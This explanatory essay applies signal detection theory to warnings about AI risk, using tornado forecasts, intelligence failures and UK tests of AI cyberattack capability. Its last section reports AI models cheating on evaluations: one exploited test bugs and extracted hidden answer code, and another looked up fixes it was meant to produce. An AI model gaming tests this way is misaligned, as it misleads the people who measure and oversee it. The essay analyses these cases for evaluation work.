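# False alarms, missed warnings and warning fatigue in the monitoring of AI

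## What a warning is, and the four ways it can turn out

People who monitor artificial intelligence (AI) for danger test new models, measure how fast abilities are growing and collect reports of misuse. They repeatedly have to decide whether what they have seen justifies a warning, and the evidence rarely settles the matter. If they warn on thin evidence, they will raise many false alarms, but if they wait for proof, some dangers will arrive without a warning. People who hear a great many warnings may also stop paying attention to them, even when the warnings are sound, which is called warning fatigue. Weather forecasters, intelligence officers, doctors and airport security staff faced these problems long before AI researchers did, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

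A warning is a claim that a danger exists or is coming, made before the harm by someone who cannot be sure, to someone who can do something about it. In *(Re)defining Warning*, a short paper from the US National Intelligence University, Proctor (2023) reviewed decades of American definitions and concluded that a warning has to be an explicit communication to a person with the authority or the means to act. An analyst's private worry doesn't qualify, and neither does a paragraph in a long report whose author hopes the right official will notice it. The warning also has to come in time. Proctor quotes John Bird, a former US National Intelligence Officer for Warning, as saying that "warning that comes too late is not warning, it is entertainment." A warning can also come too early, because the listener may not yet be able to do anything useful and may remember only that nothing happened.

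Proctor declines to say how many months ahead a warning must come, which is sensible because the answer depends on how fast the threat develops and when the listener has to decide. A company can take an old server offline the same day, while a parliament may need years to pass a law.

On this definition, a test result is a measurement, not yet a warning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had three OpenAI models attack a simulated company network called Zero Energy, whose builders had deliberately left no way in. It published the results in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* on 1 December 2026. The warning came the same day from Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British authority on computer security. In the NCSC post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026),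 he told organisations that the result changed their risks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also told them to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days, cut needless connections to the internet and take offline any old system that they cannot monitor. Haigh conceded that none of this advice was new, though the urgency was.

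### Hit, miss, false alarm, correct silence

Since the warner cannot be sure, some warnings will be wrong, and so will some decisions not to warn. More care reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. Scurich, John and Burns, in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, use airport screening to explain why. Even the best method of scoring passengers for risk will give some harmless passengers the same scores as some dangerous ones, so any cutoff will misclassify a few people. Choosing the cutoff requires both mathematics and a value judgement, and signal detection theory, the subject of the next section, deals with both.

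The four outcomes come from crossing two facts: whether the warner warned, and whether the danger was real. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, sets them out for intelligence analysts, but the classic example is older and concerns the weather. In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, gives the counts:

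| | A tornado came | No tornado came |
|---|---|---|
| **Finley forecast a tornado** | Hit: 28 | False alarm: 72 |
| **Finley forecast none** | Miss: 23 | Correct silence: 2,680 |

Finley claimed an accuracy above 95%, and on these counts he was right 96.6% of the time. A critic pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. That person would also have missed all 51 tornadoes, 28 of which Finley forecast. The share of correct answers is a poor way to judge someone who issues warnings, because the cases where they correctly give no warning far outnumber all the others.

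People rarely notice when a warning is correctly withheld. McClelland says the public judges American intelligence in this century largely by one miss, the attacks of 11 September 2001, and one false alarm, the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The agencies get no credit for all the countries they rightly did not accuse of having such weapons.

Suppose someone warns that a new AI model can help attackers break into well-defended companies. The warning is a hit if the model does give attackers that help, and a false alarm if it doesn't. If nobody warns and the break-ins follow, that is a miss. If nobody warns and the model gives attackers nothing of use, the silence was correct. These are the same four outcomes as in Finley's tornado table, but AI warnings are harder to sort into them because people can disagree for a long time about what a warning claimed, whereas a tornado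 either touched down or it didn't.

The Zero Energy result shows that whether a warning counts as a hit can depend heavily on its wording. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If the claim is that these models can take over a hardened simulated network without human help, the test nearly makes it a hit. The remaining doubt is that an error in AISI's set-up let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. If the claim is that AI attackers will now break into real companies with good defences, the test doesn't settle it, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and no security team, human or AI, was there to respond. Haigh said that nobody should read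 the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If a year passes without such a break-in, a critic could call the warning a false alarm, and Haigh could answer, with some justification, that he had never promised one.

It is just as hard to judge whether a decision not to warn is correct. Sol's failures in one test are evidence that it is harmless, but they don't establish it. AISI also noted that better software around a model, a bigger budget or a human steering it could improve results on the range, and an attacker might supply all of these.

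The table also scores only the decision to warn, not what the audience did next. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures. She asks separately whether the analysis was right, whether the warning reached the people who could act, and whether they took it seriously. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American intelligence described the coming attack in detail and the US government accepted it. The French and German governments did not, partly because they remembered Iraq. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. The table counts the warning as a hit, even though it might as well have been a miss for him.

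### Two numbers that people confuse

Two common measures of how often a warner raises false alarms have nearly the same name but can give very different results.

The *false-alarm ratio* is the share of issued warnings that are false. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that draw a warning. Suppose an evaluator examines 20 AI models, 4 of which could help attackers. She warns about 5 models and is right about 3 of them. Two of her 5 warnings are false, so her false-alarm ratio is 40%. She warns about 2 of the 16 harmless models, so her false-alarm rate is 12.5%. She also has one miss and 14 correct silences.

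The gap is far wider for Finley. Of his 100 tornado forecasts, 72 were false, a ratio of 72%. But no tornado came on 2,752 occasions, and he forecast one on only 72 of them, a rate of about 2.6%. Both figures are correct, but a critic of Finley would quote the first and a defender the second.

Specialists also confuse the two. The abstract of *False alarms and close calls*, an article about American tornado warnings, gives a national "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for 2003 and explains that only about one warning in four came true. That figure is a ratio, because it divides false alarms by all warnings. *Corrigendum* (2009) corrected the term and added a survey of articles published in the American Meteorological Society's journals between 2001 and 2007. Of the 26 that used the terms, 10 used them in a way that conflicted with the accepted definitions. *Corrigendum* advises researchers to state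 how they calculated their figures. Readers who see a percentage of false alarms should check what the number of false alarms was divided by.

The two numbers differ because of the *base rate*, which is how often the danger is present among all the cases examined. DTC's *High-Resolution Hurricane Test*, a guide to checking forecasts, defines it using only the observed events, not the forecasts. For Finley, it was 51 tornadoes in 2,803 forecasts, or 1.8%.

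McClelland's example is a company that tests its staff for drugs. The test catches 95% of drug users and wrongly flags only 5% of everyone else. About 2% of the staff use drugs. Out of 1,000 employees, 20 are users, and the test catches 19 of them but also raises 49 false alarms among the other 980. An employee who tests positive therefore has only a 28% chance of being a user. The first row below is McClelland's case, and the other two apply the same test to workforces in which drug use is more common.

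| Base rate | Hits per 1,000 people | False alarms per 1,000 people | False-alarm rate | False-alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 | 49 | 5% | 72% |
| 20% | 190 | 40 | 5% | 17% |
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 5% | 5% |

The test and its false-alarm rate stay the same, but the false-alarm ratio falls from 72% to 5% because there are more real cases to find. When a danger is rare, even a very good detector will raise more false alarms than hits, so a large number of false alarms does not prove that the people running it are careless or dishonest.

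This matters for AI because nobody knows the base rate. Two of the three models that AISI ran on Zero Energy solved it, but three models from one company are weak evidence about models in general. The base rate would also depend on whether we counted every model on the market or only the most capable few. Nobody keeps count of the harmless models that drew no warning, so the false-alarm rate can't be calculated. Complaints that AI warnings keep proving false are therefore usually about the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that prove false, whatever term the speaker uses. If dangerous abilities become more common from one generation of models to the next, that ratio should fall even if the warners get no better, so a poor record from the years when such abilities were rare would be a bad guide to the next warning.

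### Who warns about AI, whom they warn, and of what

The companies that build AI models are among those who warn about them, which is unusual compared with the tobacco and asbestos industries. When a developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card describing the tests it ran and the risks it found. OpenAI did so in November 2026 for a model trained to find exploitable weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* introduces the model as a tool for defenders. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, because of concern about misuse. Since the developer is selling the product it warns about, listeners may discount the warning as advertising or trust it because it goes against the developer's interest.

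Government bodies such as AISI and the NCSC also issue warnings, sometimes jointly with other countries. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now'*). GPT-6 Cyber appeared less than five months later. Its maker built it for defence, but withheld it from most customers for fear of attackers. The June warning's status as a hit depends on whether such a tool counts as a model specialised for attack.

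The groups outside government include academic researchers, campaigners and independent evaluators, who test models they did not build. The groups overlap. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) describes an open letter in which more than 100 signatories, including developers, said that hospitals, technology firms and other companies could soon face AI-enabled attacks.

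A warning's audiences are governments, firms and the public, and they can respond to it in very different ways. Firms can patch their systems. Governments can make rules or negotiate. In the week of the Zero Energy result, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI had reached a "tipping point" and promised to put it at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. The public can mostly change a few habits and press firms and governments to act. A warning that suits one audience may be useless to another, or come too late for it.

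Warnings about AI also differ in what they claim. Some say that a model has a dangerous ability, as when AISI reported that the two Astra models could take over a hardened network unaided. Others say that progress has sped up. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI, in the same announcement, called the pace since April 2026 "striking" and found no evidence that the acceleration would slow. One of these claims can be right and the other wrong. A second laboratory can check a claim about ability by testing the model again. Checking a claim about speed takes months of measurements, and people may still disagree about whether the trend has changed.

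Then there are warnings that *catastrophe is possible*, up to the extinction of humanity, which became the subject of a public dispute in the autumn of 2026. McClelland would score detections of something that already exists and forecasts of something to come in the same way, so long as the truth eventually comes out. With catastrophe, it may come out only if the catastrophe happens. He also complains that American intelligence estimates rely on words like "could", which leave nothing to score. "AI could cause a catastrophe" has the same form, and ten years without one would not refute it. But Proctor (2024) counts attention to possibilities over probabilities among the seven principles of good warning, since people whose job is to prevent surprise cannot consider only what is likely. Both have a point, so a warning of catastrophe may well be worth making even though almost nobody can mark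 it as a hit or a false alarm while the answer is still useful.

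## Signal detection theory and where to set the alert threshold

The *alert threshold* is how strong the evidence must be before someone issues a warning, and signal detection theory is a method of choosing it. The theory began with spotting aircraft by radar in the Second World War and had reached radiology by the early 1970s, according to McClelland. It separates how good the evidence is from how much of it the warner requires, which a list of errors mixes together.

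### Two overlapping curves

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 reports about AI models. Twenty describe a real danger and 980 are harmless, but she can't tell which are which. She sums up the evidence in each report as a single score. Within each group, the scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. The harmless reports average zero and the dangerous ones average more. The gap between the two averages is the *sensitivity* of the evidence, which statisticians write as d′ ("d-prime").

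At a d′ of zero the two curves coincide and the score is worthless. At a d′ of 1.5 they still overlap a good deal, and about 65 of the harmless reports score higher than the average dangerous one. A d′ of 1.5 isn't pessimistic compared with the published values that Scurich and colleagues list: 0.8 for eyewitnesses identifying faces, 1.5 for forecasts of rain in Chicago, 2.0 for a common blood test for prostate cancer, and between 1.5 and 2.7 for lie detectors. They note that values of 3 or more are rare. McClelland's drug test, which caught 95% of users and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else, works out to a d′ of about 3.3, and he calls such a test extraordinary.

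The evaluator picks a threshold and warns about every report that scores above it. At 2.0 she gets about 6 hits, 14 misses and 22 false alarms. If that is too many misses, she can lower the threshold to 1.0, which gives about 14 hits and 156 false alarms. Changing the threshold can't reduce both errors at once, but better evidence can. If d′ were 3, a threshold of 2.0 would catch about 17 dangers with the same 22 false alarms.

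The *ROC curve* plots the hit rate, which is the share of dangerous cases that draw a warning, against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. (ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar.) At a threshold of 2.0 the evaluator has a hit rate of 31% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, and at 1.0 she has 69% and 16%. Someone who guesses will have equal rates, which fall on the graph's diagonal. Never forecasting a tornado, which the critic pointed out would beat Finley's accuracy, takes no knowledge of meteorology and corresponds to the bottom-left corner, where both rates are zero.

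Changing the threshold moves the evaluator along her curve, while raising d′ lifts the whole curve away from the diagonal. McClelland therefore wants agencies to judge their analysts by d′ or the area under the curve, rather than by hits or false alarms alone. The area is 0.5 for a guesser and about 0.86 for the evaluator, so she will score a randomly picked dangerous report above a randomly picked harmless one about 86% of the time.

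### Where the best threshold lies

Choosing a point on the curve requires weighting each type of error by how much harm it does. Suppose a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, and hits and correct silences do none.

Take one report. If the evaluator stays silent about it, her expected cost is the probability that it is dangerous times 100. If she warns, her expected cost is the probability that it is harmless times 1. The two are equal when the odds of danger are 1 to 100, and above that she should warn. Before she reads anything, the odds that a report is dangerous are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Reading it multiplies those odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more common that score is among dangerous reports than among harmless ones. To get from 1 in 49 to 1 in 100 she needs a likelihood ratio of at least 49/100, or 0.49. In general, with p for the base rate,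 the lowest likelihood ratio that justifies a warning is

β* = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

On these curves, the matching score is ln(β*)/d′ + d′/2, which is 0.27. The table compares some other choices, with a false alarm costing 1 and a miss 100. The costs are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | False-alarm ratio | Total cost |
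|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 0 | 20 | 0 | – | 2,000 |
| 2.0 | 6 | 14 | 22 | 78% | 1,405 |
| 1.0 | 14 | 6 | 156 | 92% | 773 |
| **0.27** | **18** | **2** | **384** | **96%** | **604** |
| −0.5 | 20 | 0 | 678 | 97% | 723 |
| Always warn | 20 | 0 | 980 | 98% | 980 |

Raising the threshold from 0.27 to 1.0 would prevent 228 false alarms but cause four more misses, which would add 400 to the total loss while the avoided false alarms removed only 228. On these numbers, the best threshold is therefore 0.27, even though it is barely above the score of the average harmless report and 96% of the resulting warnings are false. An outsider who saw 384 false alarms and 18 hits would probably conclude that the evaluator was alarmist. Doubling d′ to 3 wouldn't restore her credibility, because about 84% of the warnings under the best policy would still be false.

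This does not excuse every evaluator with a high false alarm ratio. One who warned about all 1,000 reports without opening them would have a ratio of 98%, which is hardly enough to distinguish her from the evaluator who read them. The calculation also gives the first false alarm the same weight as the 384th. If listeners stop responding after fifty, the later ones do far more harm than the table assumes, and the threshold should be higher.

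The same rule has a simpler form. Warn when the probability of danger, after looking at the evidence, is above

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

which here is 1/101, or just under 1%. The base rate has dropped out only because the evaluator has already used it to work out the probability.

### The cost of responding on a hit

The formulas above assume that a hit costs nothing, which is seldom true. If a warning leads a company to shut its servers down for a day, the company loses the day's business whether or not an attack was coming. In *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, Kaivanto and Steel (2019) subtract the cost of a hit from the cost of a miss, so that a missed danger counts for only as much as the warning would have saved. They likewise subtract the cost of a correct silence from the cost of a false alarm.

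Ignoring the costs of correct outcomes can set the threshold much too low. Kaivanto and Steel cite cost estimates from 1991 for lead-poisoning tests. A missed case cost $6,159 and a false alarm $168, and those two figures alone would justify treating anyone whose probability of poisoning is above 2.7%. But a case that the test caught still cost $4,361, and a correct negative cost $63. Catching a case therefore saved only $1,798 and a false alarm added $105, which raises the threshold to about 5.5%, twice as high. If responding to a warning does no good, a hit costs at least as much as a miss, and no amount of evidence justifies the warning.

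The correction is small for the evaluator. If a response carries a loss of 1 and a miss a loss of 100, a hit carries a loss of 1, which is 99 less than a miss. The minimum probability rises from 1 in 101 to 1 in 100, and the threshold from 0.27 to 0.28.

By the same calculation, the weakest warnings worth issuing produce 99 false alarms per hit, because 99 wasted responses and one useful one cost 100, as much as the miss would have cost. These warnings come from reports that score 0.28. Among reports that score 2.0, there are seven or eight harmless ones for every dangerous one, and among those that score 3.0 there are fewer than two. Averaged over all her warnings, the evaluator raises 21 or 22 false alarms per hit.

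She couldn't average 99 false alarms per hit, because even warning about every report on the desk gives only 49. With errors weighted this way, a warner elsewhere who did average 99 would have done no better than someone who never warned, because the false alarms would have done as much harm in total as the hits prevented. So the argument that a miss is a hundred times worse can justify a single doubtful warning, but it's a poor defence of a record with 99 false alarms for every hit.

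### Who chooses the prices

How bad a missed warning is compared with a false alarm is a value judgement, and philosophers have long argued about whether scientists should make such judgements. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that they can't avoid it. His reasoning, known as the argument from *inductive risk*, is that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the remaining doubt is tolerable, and how much doubt is tolerable depends on what happens if they are wrong. We should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

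Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject anything, because they can report probabilities and let others decide. This would partly work for warnings, since a minister has more right than an analyst to judge how bad a false alarm would be. But someone still needs a threshold to choose which of the 1,000 probabilities to show the minister, because sending all of them wouldn't be a warning in Proctor's sense.

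Kaivanto and Steel assume Rudner is right and ask how far values should move the threshold. They conclude that this depends heavily on the base rate, which the philosophers had mostly left out. They take a 1971 American estimate that missing a case of tuberculosis was 400 times as bad as a false alarm, and apply it to three places, using the same test, with a d′ of 1, in each. In the United States, where they put the rate of disease at 0.05%, the best threshold would wrongly flag fewer than 2% of healthy people and catch only about 14% of cases. At Romania's rate of roughly 0.12%, the best threshold would flag about 10% of healthy people. In Zambia's Lusaka province, where the rate was 0.87%, it would flag 78% of healthy people and catch 96% of cases.

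They conclude that using the general population's threshold on a group with far more tuberculosis, such as prisoners, amounts to valuing that group's lives less. An AI evaluator who demanded equally strong evidence about every model would make a similar mistake if dangerous abilities were much more common among the most capable models.

The same algebra can be used to work out what assumptions would justify a given threshold. Many scientific fields accept a false-alarm rate of 5% by convention. Kaivanto and Steel calculate that, with a d′ of 2, this is the best choice only when β* is 3.63. If a miss were ten times as bad as a false alarm, the odds against the hypotheses being tested would have to be about 36 to 1. Perhaps nobody in these fields believes either figure, and Kaivanto and Steel don't claim that anyone does. But anyone who defends a threshold has to defend some combination of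 those odds and the relative harm of a miss that would justify it.

Better evidence can increase the number of misses under the best policy, an effect that Kaivanto and Steel describe in general terms. With a d′ of only 0.5, the evaluator's best policy would be to warn about nearly everything, with 863 false alarms and about one miss. When d′ rises to 1.5, the false alarms fall to 384 but the misses rise to about two. This is an improvement, because her total cost drops by more than a third, but it would look like a decline if only misses were counted.

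### September 11 and Iraq

McClelland suspects that a notorious error pushes people towards the opposite error, and that the miss of September 11 helped to produce the false alarm over Iraq. He sees the same pattern in two naval incidents. In May 1987 the crew of the USS Stark tracked an Iraqi jet in the Persian Gulf but did not judge it hostile, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. Fourteen months later the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

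In signal detection terms, the people involved had lowered their threshold. McClelland offers this as reasonable speculation, and experiments give it some support, since subjects do shift their thresholds when researchers change the relative penalties for misses and false alarms. But the history fits another explanation just as well. Agencies that are bad at telling real threats from apparent ones will produce both misses and false alarms even if their threshold stays fixed, and we'd expect a miss followed by a false alarm a fair amount of the time anyway.

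A long run of scored forecasts from before and after 2001 could distinguish between the two explanations. If the threshold fell, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate should both have risen along a single ROC curve. If discrimination was poor, the hit rate should have been little higher than the false-alarm rate in both periods. McClelland complains that forecasters are notoriously reluctant to keep, or at least publish, such scores. The two cases are also hard to compare, because one concerned a small group's plot and the other a government's arsenal. McClelland also doubts that the agencies share one threshold. Terrorism analysts learned that they would be blamed for a miss, while weapons analysts learned from Iraq to fear being accused of exaggeration.

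Ikani notes that there were warnings about al-Qaida before the September 11 attacks, but American leaders had made missile defence the centre of their security policy and weren't receptive. To the extent that the problem was leaders not listening, a lower alert threshold among analysts would have done little to fix it.

The diagnosis matters because the remedies differ. Analysts whose threshold has slipped too low can be told to raise it, though they will then miss more real events. Poor discrimination requires better sources or better analysis, because telling analysts to be bolder or more careful only trades one kind of error for the other.

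### Warn now or wait

Unlike the evaluator, who gets one look at each report, a real analyst can usually look again the next day. By then she will know more, but her listener will have less time to act. David Blum and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell model this trade-off in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, using the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 as their case. Their analyst starts with probabilities for several scenarios and revises them as signals come in. She then either alerts the principal, the official who can act, or waits to learn more. Her choice depends on how fast the crisis is moving, how long a response would take and what she thinks the principal wants. Blum pointed out in *Revisiting Pearl Harbor with Probabilistic Early Warning*, a talk about the model, that an adviser doesn't fully know the principal's wishes.

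Suppose that waiting a month would raise the evaluator's d′ from 1.5 to 3. If a late warning were as useful as an early one, waiting would cut her total cost from 604 to 183. But if the delay allowed more than about 22% of the harm that a prompt response would have prevented, she would do better to warn now. A sensible evaluator would warn at once about the strongest cases and wait on the doubtful ones for as long as there was time.

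Blum and Paté-Cornell conclude that the Japanese fleet's radio silence as it crossed the Pacific carried a good deal of information, which the Americans misread. Copple (2024) explains in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* that Edwin Layton, a lieutenant commander tracking the fleet, took the silence to mean that the carriers were still in home waters. Land stations in Japan were sending false traffic to encourage that sort of mistake.

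Silence, like any other evidence, changes the probability of an attack according to its likelihood ratio. For example, with invented figures, if a fleet on its way to a secret attack always kept silent and carriers in port fell silent one time in five, the ratio would be 5, and silence would raise a 2% probability of attack to about 9%. That is far from proof but well above the evaluator's minimum of 1%. Blum and Paté-Cornell similarly argue that the probabilities of the various attacks in 1941 were fairly low, but the consequences were large enough for the calculation to have been worth showing to those in charge. They also allow for signals that depend on one another, because two clues with a common cause, such as a change of call signs and a silence in the same operation, can't be counted as independent.

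The model is a reconstruction by people who knew the outcome and had to choose its probabilities. It helps show which questions an analyst should have asked, but it is weaker evidence that she would have answered them correctly.

### Waiting for certainty

American military planners distinguish *ambiguous* warning, when an enemy's preparations are visible but could have other explanations, from *unambiguous* warning in the last days before a war. Copple sat in on a planning session where officers tried to define unambiguous warning and gave up after more than 90 minutes, further apart than when they began. He complains that leaders build plans that depend on unambiguous warning, which often never comes. On the morning of the Pearl Harbor attack, radar operators on Oahu picked up a group of aircraft at 7:02. They reported it, but the lieutenant on duty assumed the planes were American bombers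 and told them to disregard it. Copple argues that the two commanders in Hawaii already had enough warning to act on and were waiting for more.

If the evaluator waited until a report was at least 50% likely to be dangerous, her threshold would be 3.3 and she would catch, on average, fewer than one of the 20 dangers. If she waited for 90%, she would catch essentially none. Waiting for 90% is right only if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss. A leader who demands near-certainty before preparing for a surprise attack acts as though needless preparation were much worse than the attack, and I doubt many leaders would openly defend that view.

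Copple's argument is incomplete because its two main cases are both misses, and Copple doesn't work out the harm of responding to every ambiguous sign that came to nothing. Ikani points out that Israeli leaders in 1973 had reasons to hesitate, since calling up the reserves would have hurt the economy and might have encouraged Egypt and Syria to prepare for war. The advice to plan around ambiguous warning is sound when the first steps do little harm and are easy to undo. When the only available step is general mobilisation, the threshold ought to be higher, and a leader who waits may have weighed the harm of a false alarm against that of a miss.

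### Does the theory fit strategic surprise?

A theory built on thousands of radar traces or X-rays might fail for wars, partly because surprise attacks are rare. But rarity alone doesn't determine the best threshold, because a rare danger may also be enormous. If only one report in 10,000 were dangerous and a miss were still 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the evaluator's best threshold would be 3.8. She would catch about 1% of the dangers, and would be right to raise almost no alerts. If a miss were instead 10,000 times as bad, the best threshold would fall to 0.75 and she would catch 77%.

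The measurement problem caused by rare events is harder to fix. An agency that has faced two real attacks and warned of one has a hit rate of 50%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 1% to 99%, which is too wide to calculate a useful d′. McClelland proposes scoring the many everyday forecasts that analysts make. This would be informative if skill at routine questions carries over to major ones, but it may not. For surprise attacks, signal detection theory is still useful for reasoning about the trade-off between missed warnings and false alarms, but the data can't support a precise d′.

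The philosopher Heather Douglas has argued that when people dispute both the base rate and the strength of the evidence, even abundant evidence may never bring them to agree. Kaivanto and Steel reply in effect that leaving the base rate out doesn't help, since every threshold is right for some base rates and wrong for others. One can still calculate how much a wrong guess about the base rate would add to the total cost. Suppose the true rate is 2%. If the evaluator believes it is 0.2%, she will set her threshold too high, and her total cost will be about 1,286 instead of 604. If she believes it is 20%, she will set it too low, and the total will be about 904. Guessing ten times too low is the worse mistake here because misses are weighted so heavily, though the comparison would change if false alarms were given more weight. A warner who doesn't know the base rate can still try several and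 see whether the decision changes.

Ikani objects to the four boxes themselves. She would grade the analysis, delivery and reception of a warning separately, each on a five-step scale from full success to complete failure. Pearl Harbor supports her view. On 27 November 1941 the US Navy sent its commanders a "war warning", reprinted in *Pearl Harbor Warnings* from OLLI at George Mason University. The Navy expected an aggressive move within days, probably a landing in the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula or possibly Borneo. The message was a hit as a warning of war but very nearly a miss as a warning to the fleet at Pearl Harbor, because it did not list Hawaii as a target.

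Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, propose combining signal detection theory with the economic theory of choice, in which outcomes vary in size. In their example, a cyclist loses 10 points of enjoyment in light rain and 90 in heavy rain. Someone who cares only about the average loss can set the threshold using that average. If half of the evaluator's dangers carry a loss of 10 and the other half 190, the average is still 100 and her threshold stays where it was, provided that grave dangers don't look any different from minor ones.

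Responses can also vary in size. When a response fully prevents the harm and costs the same whether or not the danger is real, it is worth making once the probability of danger exceeds the cost of the response divided by the cost of a miss. If a miss costs 100, a response that costs 1 is worth making above a probability of 1%, and one that costs 50 only above 50%. Much of Haigh's advice after the Zero Energy test was maintenance that companies should have been doing anyway, so he didn't need much certainty to give it. Advice to disconnect a hospital would require far more certainty.

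Signal detection theory doesn't cover how a warning is delivered and received, however its outcome categories are adjusted. An evaluator can choose the best threshold and still have her warning ignored in someone's inbox.

Clever opponents are a bigger problem for the theory, because they can change the curves. Copple recounts that from the late 1960s the Egyptian army held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal that looked like preparations for an invasion. Each one was a harmless case with a high score, and Israeli analysts learned to expect them. In 1973 Egypt announced that it was mobilising reservists for the usual exercise, then said publicly that it had released 20,000 of them, and attacked two days later. The real preparations looked like the earlier exercises, so d′ had collapsed by the time of the attack. The Israelis were also monitoring the airfields, because Egyptian doctrine called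 for a war to open with a bombing campaign, and they didn't know that Egypt had dropped that part of the plan.

Against an opponent like that, an old estimate of d′ may no longer apply because the opponent has changed tactics. There is still a trade-off between misses and false alarms on any given day, but a threshold that worked last year may not work now. One defence is to make the threshold unpredictable. American airport security picks passengers for quick screening partly at random, so that an attacker can't count on being picked. Scurich and colleagues estimate that with a d′ of 1, realistic amounts of randomness increase the losses from errors by 10% to 30%. With a d′ of 2, even a moderate amount nearly doubles them, because the screeners are ignoring better information. Randomness also works only on attackers who need to know in advance how they will be treated, so it wouldn't have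 helped Israel tell an exercise from a war.

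## When a test misreads what an AI model can do

So far the evaluator has assumed that every score is accurate. An AI model's score usually comes from a *benchmark*, a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare models. In 2026, several of the best-known benchmarks turned out to have serious faults. A fault that makes a model look more capable than it is leads to false alarms, and one that makes it look less capable leads to misses.

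### Bias and noise

A *bias* is an error that pushes every score the same way. If the evaluator's scores all come out 1 point too high, her threshold of 0.27 works as if she had set it at −0.73. She separates dangerous from harmless reports as well as before, so d′ stays at 1.5, but she warns too often. *Noise* is error that is as likely to raise a score as to lower it. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 would widen both bell curves by a factor of √2 without moving their averages, which would cut d′ from 1.5 to 1.06.

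| The evaluator's scores | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2 | 384 | 604 |
| All 1 point too high | 0 | 751 | 777 |
| All 1 point too low | 8 | 99 | 921 |
| Random error added | 4 | 415 | 801 |

If she learns of the bias, she can subtract it from every score and bring the total cost back to 604, but she can't do the same with the noise because she doesn't know which scores it raised. The best she can do is lower her threshold to about −0.2, which still leaves a total cost of 774. Real faults often combine bias and noise. For example, when some models have seen a benchmark's answers and others haven't, the scores are too high on average and comparisons between models are less reliable.

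### Cheating, and answers seen in advance

METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had run with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

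| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

Anyone who relied on the 270-hour figure would have given too strong a warning about Sol's skill at long software tasks, because part of that figure reflects skill at finding the answers. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval runs up to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

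The figure of 11.3 hours may instead be too low, since a model that cheats on a task might also be able to solve it honestly. SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks from real software projects, provides some second-hand evidence for this. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports on its blog that researchers at the coding company Cursor checked how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had reached its score of 87.1%. In 63% of its successes, the model had looked up the fix in the project's history or on the web. Marking all of those as failures would have left a score of about 32%. But when Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model still scored 73.0%. If these figures are right, relying on the original score would have led to somewhat too much warning, and counting every looked-up fix as a failure would have led to far too little.

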